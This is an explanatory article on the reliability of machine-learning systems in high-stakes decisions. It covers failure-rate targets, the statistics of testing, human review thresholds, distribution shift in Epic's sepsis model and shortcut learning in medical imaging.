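# Are machine-learning systems reliable enough for high-stakes decisions? The evidence and how experts judge it

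## What reliability means and what makes a decision high-stakes

A machine-learning system derives its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Its reliability is how dependably it does its intended job over repeated use and under stated conditions. Engineers now use machine learning where mistakes do serious damage. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study from the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body of the United States, gives medical imaging, traffic control, self-driving vehicles and avionics as examples. The study also found that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers work with different methods, standards and cultures, which is one reason they judge these systems differently.

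A high-stakes decision is one whose errors can cause death, injury, loss of liberty or livelihood, or other grave harm that is hard to undo. Some of these decisions are made inside safety-critical systems, which are engineered systems whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment. Nuclear reactors, cars and airliners are standard examples. Other high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a defendant on bail, do not involve such a system.

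### How a model learns, and four kinds of system

Suppose engineers want a model that recognises pedestrians in photographs. They collect a large number of images and attach a label to each, "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". The model itself is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. A training program runs an image through the model, compares the output with the label, computes a penalty for the error, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. Write f for the model, θ for its parameters, x_i for the i-th image, y_i for its label and ℓ for the penalty. Training then searches for the θ that makes the average penalty over the n training images small:

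L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Engineers call L the loss function.

A model with a low loss on its training images may still do badly on new ones, because a model with enough parameters can fit the quirks of the particular examples it has seen. So engineers set some labelled images aside before training and test the finished model on these held-out images. If it labels 960 of 1,000 correctly, its accuracy is 96%. A benchmark is a shared test of this kind that many groups use to compare their models. But the held-out images usually come from the same collection as the training images, so the score indicates accuracy on new images only to the extent that they resemble that collection. Mathematical guarantees about performance on new inputs exist, but, as the National Academies note, they rest on assumptions that don't hold in practice.

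Language models first learn without hand-made labels, by predicting the next word of a text from the words before it. The right answer is the word that comes next in the text. Developers then train the model further for particular tasks, sometimes by rewarding or penalizing its outputs.

These methods produce four broad kinds of system. A *predictive model* turns a record into a label, a score or a forecast, such as the probability that a patient will develop sepsis. When it errs, its output is wrong, and someone else decides what to do with that output. A *perception component* does similar work inside a machine. For example, a car's vision software classifies the shape ahead as a cyclist, and the control software brakes or doesn't, without anyone reading the classification first. A *language model* answers in free text, so its possible errors are very hard to list in advance. The best known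 is hallucination, a false or invented statement presented as fact. An *AI agent* carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as browsers, databases or code. Its errors may directly change something in the world, for example by deleting a file or sending a payment.

Any of these systems includes more than a trained model when it is in use. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date repair procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, a technician accepts it, and a wrong repair follows, although no single component appears to have failed. Testing the language model alone would probably have missed the problem.

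### Reliability is not capability

Pan and colleagues come from reliability engineering, which studies how often products fail and why. They hold that a claim of reliability is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, an operational envelope and evidence. The operational envelope, which other engineers call the operational domain, is the range of conditions for which a system was designed and tested.

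Their demanding definition of failure covers both wrong results and unacceptable ways of reaching right ones, such as an unauthorised action or a breach of privacy. A correct answer that rests on invalid reasoning also counts as a failure. But a system that detects a gap in its own reasoning and hands the case to a person has, on their account, worked properly. A system that handed over every case would never fail by this definition but would be useless, so a failure rate needs to come with the share of cases the system handled itself.

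A system's operational domain covers its intended users, its inputs, the tools it depends on, the changes its designers expect, and any attempts to deceive it. Evidence of reliability combines tests before release with monitoring and incident analysis afterwards. This evidence goes out of date, so a developer who swaps the model, rewrites its instructions or connects a new tool has to retest whatever the change affects.

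Older data on self-driving cars illustrate how to measure reliability. Between December 2017 and November 2019, companies testing these cars on California's public roads had to report every disengagement, a moment when the car left autonomous mode. Waymo reported 224 disengagements, and Zoox, a smaller rival, reported 58. But Waymo's cars drove much farther, so its rate was 0.083 disengagements per thousand miles, while Zoox's was 0.593, about seven times as high. Even the rate per mile depends on how failure is defined. A disengagement is not a crash, and dangerous driving isn't counted if the test driver does nothing and the car stays in autonomous mode.

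Capability, by contrast, is what a system can do at its best or on average, and benchmark scores measure it. Averages omit information that matters in use, such as when a system fails. Two models might both score 96% even though one fails on every image taken in fog and almost no others, while the other fails at random. An operator can keep the first model indoors or switch it off in foggy weather, but can't avoid the second model's failures this way.

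A factory trial from November 2026 shows how much capability and reliability can differ. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind model that takes in images and language and outputs a robot's movements, and presented it as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. Google DeepMind had tested the model with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), Apptronik's humanoid robots picked up loose metal brackets on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, and placed them in designated containers with a 96% success rate. The partners call the project a proof of concept.

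This result is impressive as a demonstration of capability but thin as evidence of reliability. The robots worked on real factory lines, and 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, reported that Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said performance dropped only slightly in the move there. Monitor's *Googlova umetna inteligenca v Mercedesovih tovarnah razvršča avtomobilske dele*, a Slovenian magazine report, notes that Google did not disclose how long the trial ran, how many parts the robots sorted, how fast they worked, or how often people had to help them. The last omission may be the most serious, since a failure can pass as a success if nobody records that a person stepped in. The number of parts matters too, because 9,600 successes in 10,000 attempts are far stronger evidence than 96 in 100, even though the percentage is the same.

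The meaning of the figure also depends on whether it counts brackets or trays. If the robot places 96% of brackets correctly and a tray holds 20, only about 44% of trays come out without a mistake (0.96 to the power of 20, assuming errors are independent). If 96% of whole trays come out right, the robot is much more reliable.

That success rate doesn't hold for other tasks either. In 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese technology report, the same model closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, took down a hanging cup in 75% and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. The earlier model had managed 0%, 29% and 0%. The new model was clearly more capable, but none of its rates would satisfy someone who needed the job done every time. Google DeepMind itself distinguishes capability from reliability where people's safety is concerned. Its page *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*,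 which predates this model, describes robots designed to stop when a person enters their working area, then adds that the feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

### What raises the stakes

At a 4% failure rate, the robot would fail on 40 of the 1,000 parts it handled in a warehouse shift. Each time, someone would lose a minute or two picking a bracket off the floor or finding it in the wrong bin. But the loss depends on where the robot works. O’Shei (2026), in *Skill count hides the reliability gap in robotics*, a short post by an engineer, points out that on a car line one dropped bracket halts the station and backs up everything behind it. Production managers therefore want thousands of consecutive cycles without an error that needs a manual reset.

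If a machine with the same record clamped a blood vessel in 1,000 operations, 40 patients would bleed. The surgeon would have seconds to respond, and a death could not be reversed. But a robot that laid out instruments in the same operating theatre, with a nurse checking the tray before the first incision, would be closer to the warehouse case. The stakes depend more on the particular decision than on the room or the industry.

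Safety engineers express part of this with the notion of risk, which combines how often harm occurs with how bad it is. Pan and colleagues give a simple version for AI systems:

R ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

Here P is the probability that the system breaks a safety requirement, and E is the average severity of the consequences when it does. A rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can score the same on this measure. The paper also warns about AI agents, whose failures are mostly harmless but occasionally catastrophic. For these agents, an average taken from a short record can be badly wrong, because a catastrophe that would raise it sharply may not have happened yet.

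Whether an error can be undone matters separately, because it determines whether people can use what they learn from the error. In 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a government report that contained apparent AI-generated errors, including nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation. Money could repair some of the damage from that embarrassing mistake, but it can't undo a wrongful amputation or two years in prison.

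The stakes also depend on how many people an error can affect. A doctor with a mistaken habit harms that doctor's own patients, while a flaw in a model that 500 hospitals use can affect patients in all of them on the same day. Speed matters too, because it limits the chance to correct an error. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres in a second, so a perception error can cause a collision before a passenger has looked up. A mistaken loan refusal takes effect slowly enough for an appeal, but an appeal helps only if somebody can tell that the decision may be wrong. Some errors look exactly like correct outputs, as in the case of the technician who had no visible reason to doubt the out-of-date procedure.

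How much risk is acceptable is partly a social choice, so measuring a system's failure rate can't settle how many failures people should tolerate. The National Academies define tolerable risk as the level that society accepts in a given context, and call a system safe when its risk falls below that level. The level varies with time and use. The Wright brothers accepted dangers that no airline passenger would accept today, and the same aircraft may face one standard in military service and another in commercial use.

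### Advising a person and acting alone

A system advises when a person decides what to do with its output, and acts alone when its output takes effect without anyone's approval. Suppose a model reads medical scans and gets 4% of them wrong. If it acts alone, 40 wrong decisions in every 1,000 reach patients. If a radiologist reviews every reading and catches nine errors in ten, 4 do. The review lowers the overall error rate from 4% to 0.4% without any improvement in the model, but the radiologist has to check 1,000 readings to catch 36 mistakes.

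That calculation depends heavily on the "nine in ten". A reviewer who has grown used to a machine that is nearly always right may catch far fewer errors, and bad advice can also lead a person to abandon a correct judgement. Sometimes no competent reviewer exists. Air Canada's chatbot only gave information, but it misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, and the dispute went to a Canadian tribunal as *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). People who ask about a fare rule generally don't know it, so they can't easily notice a wrong answer.

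Driving has a recognised scale of automation, which runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation in all conditions. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver stays engaged and ready to take over. At Level 3 the driver may stop watching but must respond when the car requests it. At Level 4 the car needs no human intervention under predefined operating conditions. The same vision software could in principle serve at Level 2 and at Level 4. If it overlooks a cyclist at Level 2, an attentive driver can still brake, but at Level 4 some other part of the car has to catch the error.

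This is why Pan and colleagues advise organisations to start with tasks in which a person confirms the result, such as finding similar past failures or extracting information from work orders. They would require approval for irreversible actions until the controls have proved reliable in actual use. An error rate that is acceptable for a suggestion can therefore be far too high for an action, even when the model and the task are the same.

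Asking whether machine learning is reliable enough for high-stakes decisions in general is therefore of little use. The question can be answered once someone specifies the task (including who or what could stop an error from taking effect), the standard of comparison, and the evidence that would count. The standard is often the human baseline, the error rate of the people who do the task now. In other cases it is a fixed limit, which for the most critical engineered subsystems can be a failure rate below one in a billion. For the robot in Sindelfingen, the question might be whether, on this line and at its normal pace, it misplaces brackets no more often than the workers who sort them today, according to a log that records every attempt and every rescue.

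## How rare failures must be, and how much testing would show it

### Where the targets come from

Aviation has the best-known numerical target. Under *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, designers list the ways an airliner's systems could fail and grade each by its effects. A major failure, which might injure passengers or significantly raise the crew's workload, may happen at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is once in 10 million hours for a hazardous failure, which might kill a small number of people, and about once in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per flight hour) for a catastrophic failure, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft.

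A limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is less extreme than it looks, because it has to protect a whole fleet over its whole life. The FAA wants these failures to be so improbable that nobody expects one on any aircraft of a given type during that type's entire service life. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. That is roughly 100 million flight hours, so at 10⁻⁹ per hour the chance of at least one such failure is about 10%. An airliner also has many systems that could fail catastrophically, and the limit applies to each kind of failure separately, so the overall chance can be higher.

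Many other industries use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety equipment. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Equipment that acts only rarely, such as an emergency shutdown in a chemical plant, has a limit on failures per demand. Equipment that runs constantly has a limit on dangerous failures per hour. itemis, a software company, gives the bands in its glossary:

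| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The National Academies suggest that traffic lights could need SIL 1, while the computers that move an aircraft's control surfaces would need SIL 4.

Engineers disagree about whether such numbers apply to software. Hardware wears out at a measurable rate, whereas a programming mistake is there from the first day. According to itemis, the bands cover only random hardware failures, and the standard deals with software faults through requirements on how developers work. Littlewood and Strigini think it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical targets when the equipment around it has them. Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, explained in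 *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that software can have a failure rate even though it never wears out, because the inputs that expose its mistakes arrive unpredictably. The same reasoning applies to a trained model, which may mislabel a particular image every time, but how often such images turn up depends on conditions outside the model.

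### 97% against one in a billion

The National Academies used a target of this kind to show how far machine learning falls short. They compared the 97.0% accuracy of a leading vision model on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, with an error rate of 10⁻⁹, which they called a common baseline for safety-critical systems. They concluded that existing machine-learning methods alone can't close the gap. The accuracy figure comes from a 2019 paper, but the main difficulty with the comparison is that the two figures have different units. The accuracy is per image, while targets as small as 10⁻⁹ are normally per hour, though the National Academies give no unit for theirs.

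A camera whose software classifies ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, gets 1,080 of them wrong every hour if its error rate is 3%. If every wrong label were a catastrophe, a target of 10⁻⁹ catastrophes per hour would require an error rate of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image (10⁻⁹ divided by 36,000). The 3% rate would then be about a trillion times too high. Dividing 3% by 10⁻⁹ gives only 30 million, which understates the gap because it compares a rate per image with a rate per hour.

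But hardly any wrong label is a catastrophe. A model that confuses two breeds of dog loses a point on ImageNet, and a car would brake the same way for either. A car that misses a cyclist in one frame gets another look a tenth of a second later, though this helps less than one might hope, because an odd-looking cyclist can fool the software for many frames in a row. A fairer calculation has three factors:

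catastrophes per hour = images per hour × errors per image × share of errors that end in catastrophe

With 36,000 images an hour and a 3% error rate, the last factor has to be about 10⁻¹², or one error in a trillion. A vision model with anything like this accuracy therefore can't meet the target by itself, and even at 99.9% accuracy it would make 36 errors an hour. The comparison doesn't measure how much better the model needs to become, because nearly all the protection has to come from the rest of the system. The National Academies similarly conclude that safety engineers must design systems with lower failure rates than their machine-learning components can achieve.

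### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a developer has a much more modest target, one failure in 1,000 decisions, and wants to show that a system meets it. Let p be the probability that the system fails on any one trial. Assume that the trials are independent and that p stays the same throughout. If n trials pass without a failure, the probability of that clean run was (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p makes a clean run unlikely, so the run is evidence against large values of p. The 95% upper limit is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

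(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last line follows because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

To show that a system meets a target of 10⁻³ failures per decision, the developer needs 3,000 consecutive decisions without a failure. A hospital or bank could manage that if someone can establish the right answer in each case. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 decisions. The system's failure rate must also be well below the target for it to have a good chance of passing. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 decisions without a failure, and even one ten times better would fail at least once about a quarter of the time.

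For 10⁻⁹ per hour the same formula gives 3 billion failure-free hours. One machine running day and night would need some 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli considered a still stricter requirement, a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. They calculated that testers would wait an average of more than a million years for the first failure with one unit on test, and 114 years with 10,000 units running side by side. They also examined whether the trend in reliability as engineers find and fix bugs could replace the missing test time. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and the last of those bugs alone would take more than 300,000 years to appear.

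Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem by asking what an observer should believe. Someone with no prior opinion watches a system run for t₀ hours without failure. On their analysis, the probability that it survives another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A thousand hours of testing without a failure therefore justify even odds that the next thousand will also be failure-free, and even odds for a billion hours require a billion hours of testing. An observer who has only a thousand hours of testing, and wants even odds for a million more, must have believed before the test that the system was likely to be that reliable.

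Human drivers set a less demanding standard than aircraft, but showing that self-driving cars meet it would still take a great deal of testing. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, starts from the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure formula, cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show only that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human one, testers would need about 11 billion miles, or five centuries with the same fleet, for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the zero-failure formula requires only 3.9 million miles without an injury, which the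 fleet could drive in two months.

The time needed depends on the size of the fleet. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring a death rate like the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. On a mailing list for safety engineers, the software researcher Derek Jones called that figure "just silly", because 100,000 cars driven an hour a day for 250 days a year would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation at all. Strigini seems right, because gathering the evidence with 100,000 cars would require the public to accept the risk before it had been measured.

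### Ways around the bound

Nobody certifies an airliner on test hours alone. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system can be impossible, and lets manufacturers rely on development assurance, which means writing down every requirement and checking the design against them, with more rigor where a failure would be worse. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) repeated their blunt paraphrase of an earlier version of this approach: regulators demand a very low failure probability and, because nobody can prove it, settle for some other, insufficient method. Some practitioners whom Littlewood and Strigini respect object instead to putting a probability on design faults, which they think wastes money and invites self-delusion.

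According to the National Academies, at the 2022 fatality rate a person could take a jet flight every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Aviation's process therefore appears to work, although Littlewood and Strigini complain that the industry has gathered little hard evidence on which practices are responsible. Machine learning can't simply adopt this process, because a conventional component has a written specification to check against, whereas the specification of a learned component is, as the National Academies put it, a set of training examples. Those examples don't state what the component should do with an object that none of them contains.

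A developer can also appeal to *prior evidence*, such as a good record with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this. If n earlier projects all met their target, and the observer began with no opinion, the probability that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes out of eight, that is 90%, and the remaining 10% chance of missing the target makes the record a poor basis for claiming one failure in a billion hours. The formula also assumes that the ninth product is similar to the first eight, and there is no accepted measure of similarity for software. A model retrained on new data may or may not be similar enough to its predecessor. Mathematical proof is firmer support, but it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

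*Simulation* removes the shortage of testing hours. Computers can now run enormous numbers of test cases cheaply, which Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 as real progress. They added that the doubt then shifts to whether the test equipment is accurate and whether the oracle, the procedure that decides if each answer was right, is correct. A billion simulated miles are weak evidence about driving in low sun on a wet road if the simulator draws the glare badly. An oracle that makes the same mistakes as the model will mark them as correct.

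*Accelerated testing* runs a system faster or under harsher conditions than it will meet in use. Speed helps most when the system normally makes few decisions. Butler and Finelli calculated that, if each test takes a tenth of a second, demonstrating a 10⁻⁹ failure probability over ten hours would take over a million years for a system that handles ten inputs a second, but 1.3 years for one that handles one input a day. Aircraft controls can't benefit, because their inputs always arrive quickly. A model that reads scans or scores loan applications could benefit as far as computing time is concerned, but its testers run short of cases with a known right answer.

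Pan and colleagues describe the harsher kind of testing, in which engineers corrupt the inputs, break the tools an AI agent depends on, or send a vehicle out in bad weather. This finds failures quickly, but to turn them into a failure rate, engineers also need to know how often the harsh conditions occur in use. If a car fails on one foggy trip in 100, and one trip in 100 is foggy, fog causes one failure in 10,000 trips. Adding up these figures for each condition gives an overall rate, but it leaves out failures caused by conditions that nobody thought of.

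*Near-miss data* replace a rare harm with a more common event that tends to accompany it. Kalra and Paddock estimate that showing a 20% improvement takes 65 million miles for reported crashes, against 11 billion for deaths. American drivers have roughly 170 reported crashes for every death, so a developer might estimate deaths by dividing the number of crashes by 170. That assumes the ratio of crashes to deaths is the same for machines as for people. A car that never had minor collisions but occasionally failed to see a stationary lorry at motorway speed would look very safe by this measure.

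Developers usually combine several of these arguments, which supports a stronger claim than any one of them alone. Littlewood and Strigini see no fixed numerical limit on such claims, since a reactor protection system of a few lines of code allows stronger claims than a large air traffic system. They still expect combined evidence to fall orders of magnitude short of the most extreme targets. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that the expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents are "so often wrong". All these methods also need the system and its use to stay much the same, which is difficult when a developer updates a model every few months.

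### When a second look is worth its price

Most high-stakes decisions don't need a billion-to-one record, because somebody can pay for a check before an error takes effect. Let p be the probability that the system is wrong about a particular case, L the loss if an error goes through, and c the cost of a review. If the review reliably catches errors, the case should go to a reviewer when

p × L > c

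or, equivalently, when p is greater than c/L. Suppose a wrong decision costs $10,000 and a review costs $50. The threshold is 50/10,000, or 0.5%. A case with a 2% chance of error carries an expected loss of $200 and deserves the review. A case with a 0.1% chance carries an expected loss of $10, so the organisation does better to accept the system's answer. If reviewers catch only half the errors, a review is worth half as much and the threshold doubles to 1%.

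The rule applies to each case separately, so an average error rate can't replace it. Suppose 950 of 1,000 cases each have a 0.1% chance of error and the other 50 each have a 10% chance. The average is about 0.6%, just over the threshold, so a manager who knew only the average would review every case, at a cost of $50,000. Reviewing only the 50 doubtful cases costs $2,500 and leaves about one expected error among the rest, for a total cost of roughly $12,000. The saving depends on how well the system can identify the doubtful cases.

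Averages mislead even more when errors differ in cost. Two models might each make 100 errors in 10,000 decisions, making both 99% accurate. If the first model's errors cost $1,000 each, the total is $100,000. If 99 of the second model's errors cost $100 each and one costs $5 million, the second model does about 50 times as much damage. A trial of 1,000 cases may not reveal this, since it has about a 90% chance of missing an error that occurs once in 10,000. When a case has $5 million at stake, the review threshold falls from 0.5% to 0.001%, and few models can reliably estimate so small a probability. An organisation would do better to review every such case, whatever the model's confidence.

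The rule also requires a number for how bad the loss is, and people disagree deeply about what that number should be for a death or a wrongful year in prison. The FAA's scale sets a maximum frequency for each class of harm, so it doesn't need such a number.

### A fixed limit, or better than people?

That leaves the choice of standard: an absolute limit, as in aviation, or the human baseline.

The argument for using human performance as the baseline is that people already do a lot of harm. Road crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013. If cars with a 20% lower death rate had done all the driving, about 6,500 of those people would have survived, and a regulator who kept such cars off the road for missing a stricter target would bear some responsibility for those deaths. Even Littlewood and Strigini, who are strict about aircraft, made this argument about robotic surgery in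 1993. Human surgeons fail fairly often, so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients, partly by performing operations that no human hand could. A high human error rate also makes it easier to test whether a machine is better. If experts get 4% of cases wrong, a trial with a few thousand cases can show whether a model does better.

Supporters of an absolute limit reply that the human baseline is hard to define. Kalra and Paddock note that American traffic deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, much of it because of better vehicle design, so a machine that matches drivers today may be less safe than drivers in the future. Alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes, so a machine as safe as the average driver could be more dangerous than a sober driver. An average also doesn't show who gets hurt. A system could save drunk drivers while killing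 pedestrians whom an ordinary driver would have seen and who never agreed to that exchange.

The most persuasive argument for a fixed limit is that a flaw in a model can affect every place the model is used at once. One surgeon's fatigue doesn't affect other surgeons' work, so the human baseline offers little guidance on this kind of flaw.

A related dispute is about how soon to adopt self-driving cars. Strigini mentions another RAND report, which urged early adoption despite the difficulty of proving the cars safe, arguing that it would bring much safer roads sooner. Today's road users would then carry extra risk for the benefit of later ones, who would not get that benefit if the forecast is wrong.

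Littlewood and Strigini would allow a looser target for some systems, at least early in their working lives, if the people who set it present it as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. They object to overstating the technical evidence instead. On that basis, the human baseline suits tasks in which people err often and each error is small and separate, such as reading scans one at a time with a way to correct mistakes. An absolute limit is better where one fault could harm many people before anyone can intervene, even though testing alone will rarely show that a system meets it.

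## Why good test results may not carry over to real use

The rule of three assumes that a system's failure probability stays the same from one trial to the next. Even a very long test without failures is weak evidence if that probability changes once the system goes into use. It can change because the data change, the model relies on a clue that works only in the test data, or somebody is trying to make the system fail. Some decisions also depend on outcomes so hard to predict that no model does well on them, even in the test.

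### When the data change

The theory behind ordinary testing assumes that every example, whether the model meets it in training, in the test or in use, is an independent draw from one probability distribution. Call that distribution P. A held-out test estimates the expected penalty under P:

R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(x), y)]

In use, the cases come from a distribution Q, and users care about R_Q(f). If Q differs from the test distribution P, which is called distribution shift, the test score estimates R_P(f) instead of R_Q(f). A larger test doesn't help, because it only estimates R_P(f) more precisely.

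When a hospital buys a new scanner, the model's inputs change. A new virus can change what a fever means, and so change the relation between the input and the correct answer. A change in how common a disease is can also sharply reduce the share of an alarm's alerts that are right, even if the model stays the same. Suppose an alarm catches 60% of patients who have a disease and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, it flags 60 of them and 90 others, so 40% of its alerts are right. If only 20 have the disease, it flags 12 of them and 98 others, so 11% of its alerts are right.

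The National Academies partly attribute machine learning's shortfall in safety-critical work to statistical assumptions of this kind, which give little weight to rare events. A condition that appears in one training image out of 10,000 usually contributes very little to the average penalty, so a model can fail on it and still keep that average low. Training data would have to include every variation that matters in use, and nobody can check before deployment that they do. Software that detects unfamiliar inputs depends on the same assumption.

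The best-documented medical case is a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Researchers grade such models mainly by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model.

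In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an outside test of the sepsis model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model had an AUROC of 0.63 there and caught 33% of sepsis cases, and that 12% of its alerts were right. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of AUROCs across several outside tests, from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83.

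Distribution shift was probably only part of the problem. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, also point to how Epic had defined sepsis and its use of antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so if the model's score rises after the order, a test counts it as a correct warning even though the doctor didn't need it.

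Epic released a second version in 2022, built from many small decision trees, which each health system can retrain on its own records. Wong and colleagues evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had each retrained it. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original, and it did better than the original at every site.

The model still behaved very differently from hospital to hospital. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory, in Atlanta, could set it at 37. A hospital that copied another's setting could therefore miss many more patients or give its nurses far too many alerts. At these thresholds, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, and staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. The study also had to exclude 30% of Michigan's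 sepsis cases because they began in the first hour of care, before a blood count was available, and the model gives no dependable score that early.

An accuracy figure also depends on what counts as sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained copy of the new version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, without showing clinicians the scores. The AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three established definitions they used. Under the definition that gave 0.89, the AUROC fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, an order that often means a doctor suspects sepsis. Part of the new model's measured accuracy may therefore still come from what doctors have already noticed. But a cut-off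 at the first antibiotic order made no difference, and a similar correction in the four-system study lowered the AUROC by at most 0.03.

Local training can't prepare a model for conditions that haven't occurred yet. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the original model's alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, and the share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained. The study didn't measure accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

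More data can reduce the harm from distribution shift if they cover the conditions of use. Epic changed the type of model and fixed other faults at the same time, so the improvement can't all be attributed to local data. There is clearer evidence from image recognition. In 2021 OpenAI introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. CLIP and an older model both scored 76% on ImageNet, but on photographs of household objects in odd positions CLIP scored 72% and the older model 33%. Alex Fang and colleagues found in 2022 that the diversity of the training images explained most of this robustness. In August 2025 more than 100 health-care organisations were still using Epic's original model.

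### Shortcuts that work only in the test

Training favours any pattern that lowers the average penalty, even one unrelated to the task. An unrelated pattern that happens to work in the available data is called a shortcut. A held-out test can't expose a shortcut, because the held-out data contain the same pattern.

In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. The network's AUROC was 0.93 on held-out images from these two sources but about 0.82 on images from a third, Indiana University. The researchers also showed that a network could identify which hospital system an X-ray came from with more than 99.9% accuracy. Ranking the held-out images from the first two sources only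 by hospital system would have given an AUROC of 0.86.

Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, described a broader problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, first posted in 2020. A training process is underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on the test but work in different ways. The researchers trained one image classifier 50 times, changing only the random numbers used in training, such as those that set the starting parameters. The copies' accuracy barely varied on the ordinary test, but it varied more than ten times as much on pixelated versions of the same images.

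The same pattern appeared in a model that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Copies that were equally good on familiar cameras performed differently on a type of camera missing from the training data. The developer couldn't tell the copies apart by their test scores, so a clinic with that camera would get a good copy or a bad one by luck.

The obvious remedy is to test the system on data where the clue no longer predicts the right answer, such as X-rays from a hospital where pneumonia is rare but the image style is the same. The National Academies want developers to run such tests, but say that practical ways to prevent or detect these false patterns still need research. A tester has to suspect a particular clue before designing a test for it, and few people would guess that a system might diagnose pneumonia from the style of an X-ray.

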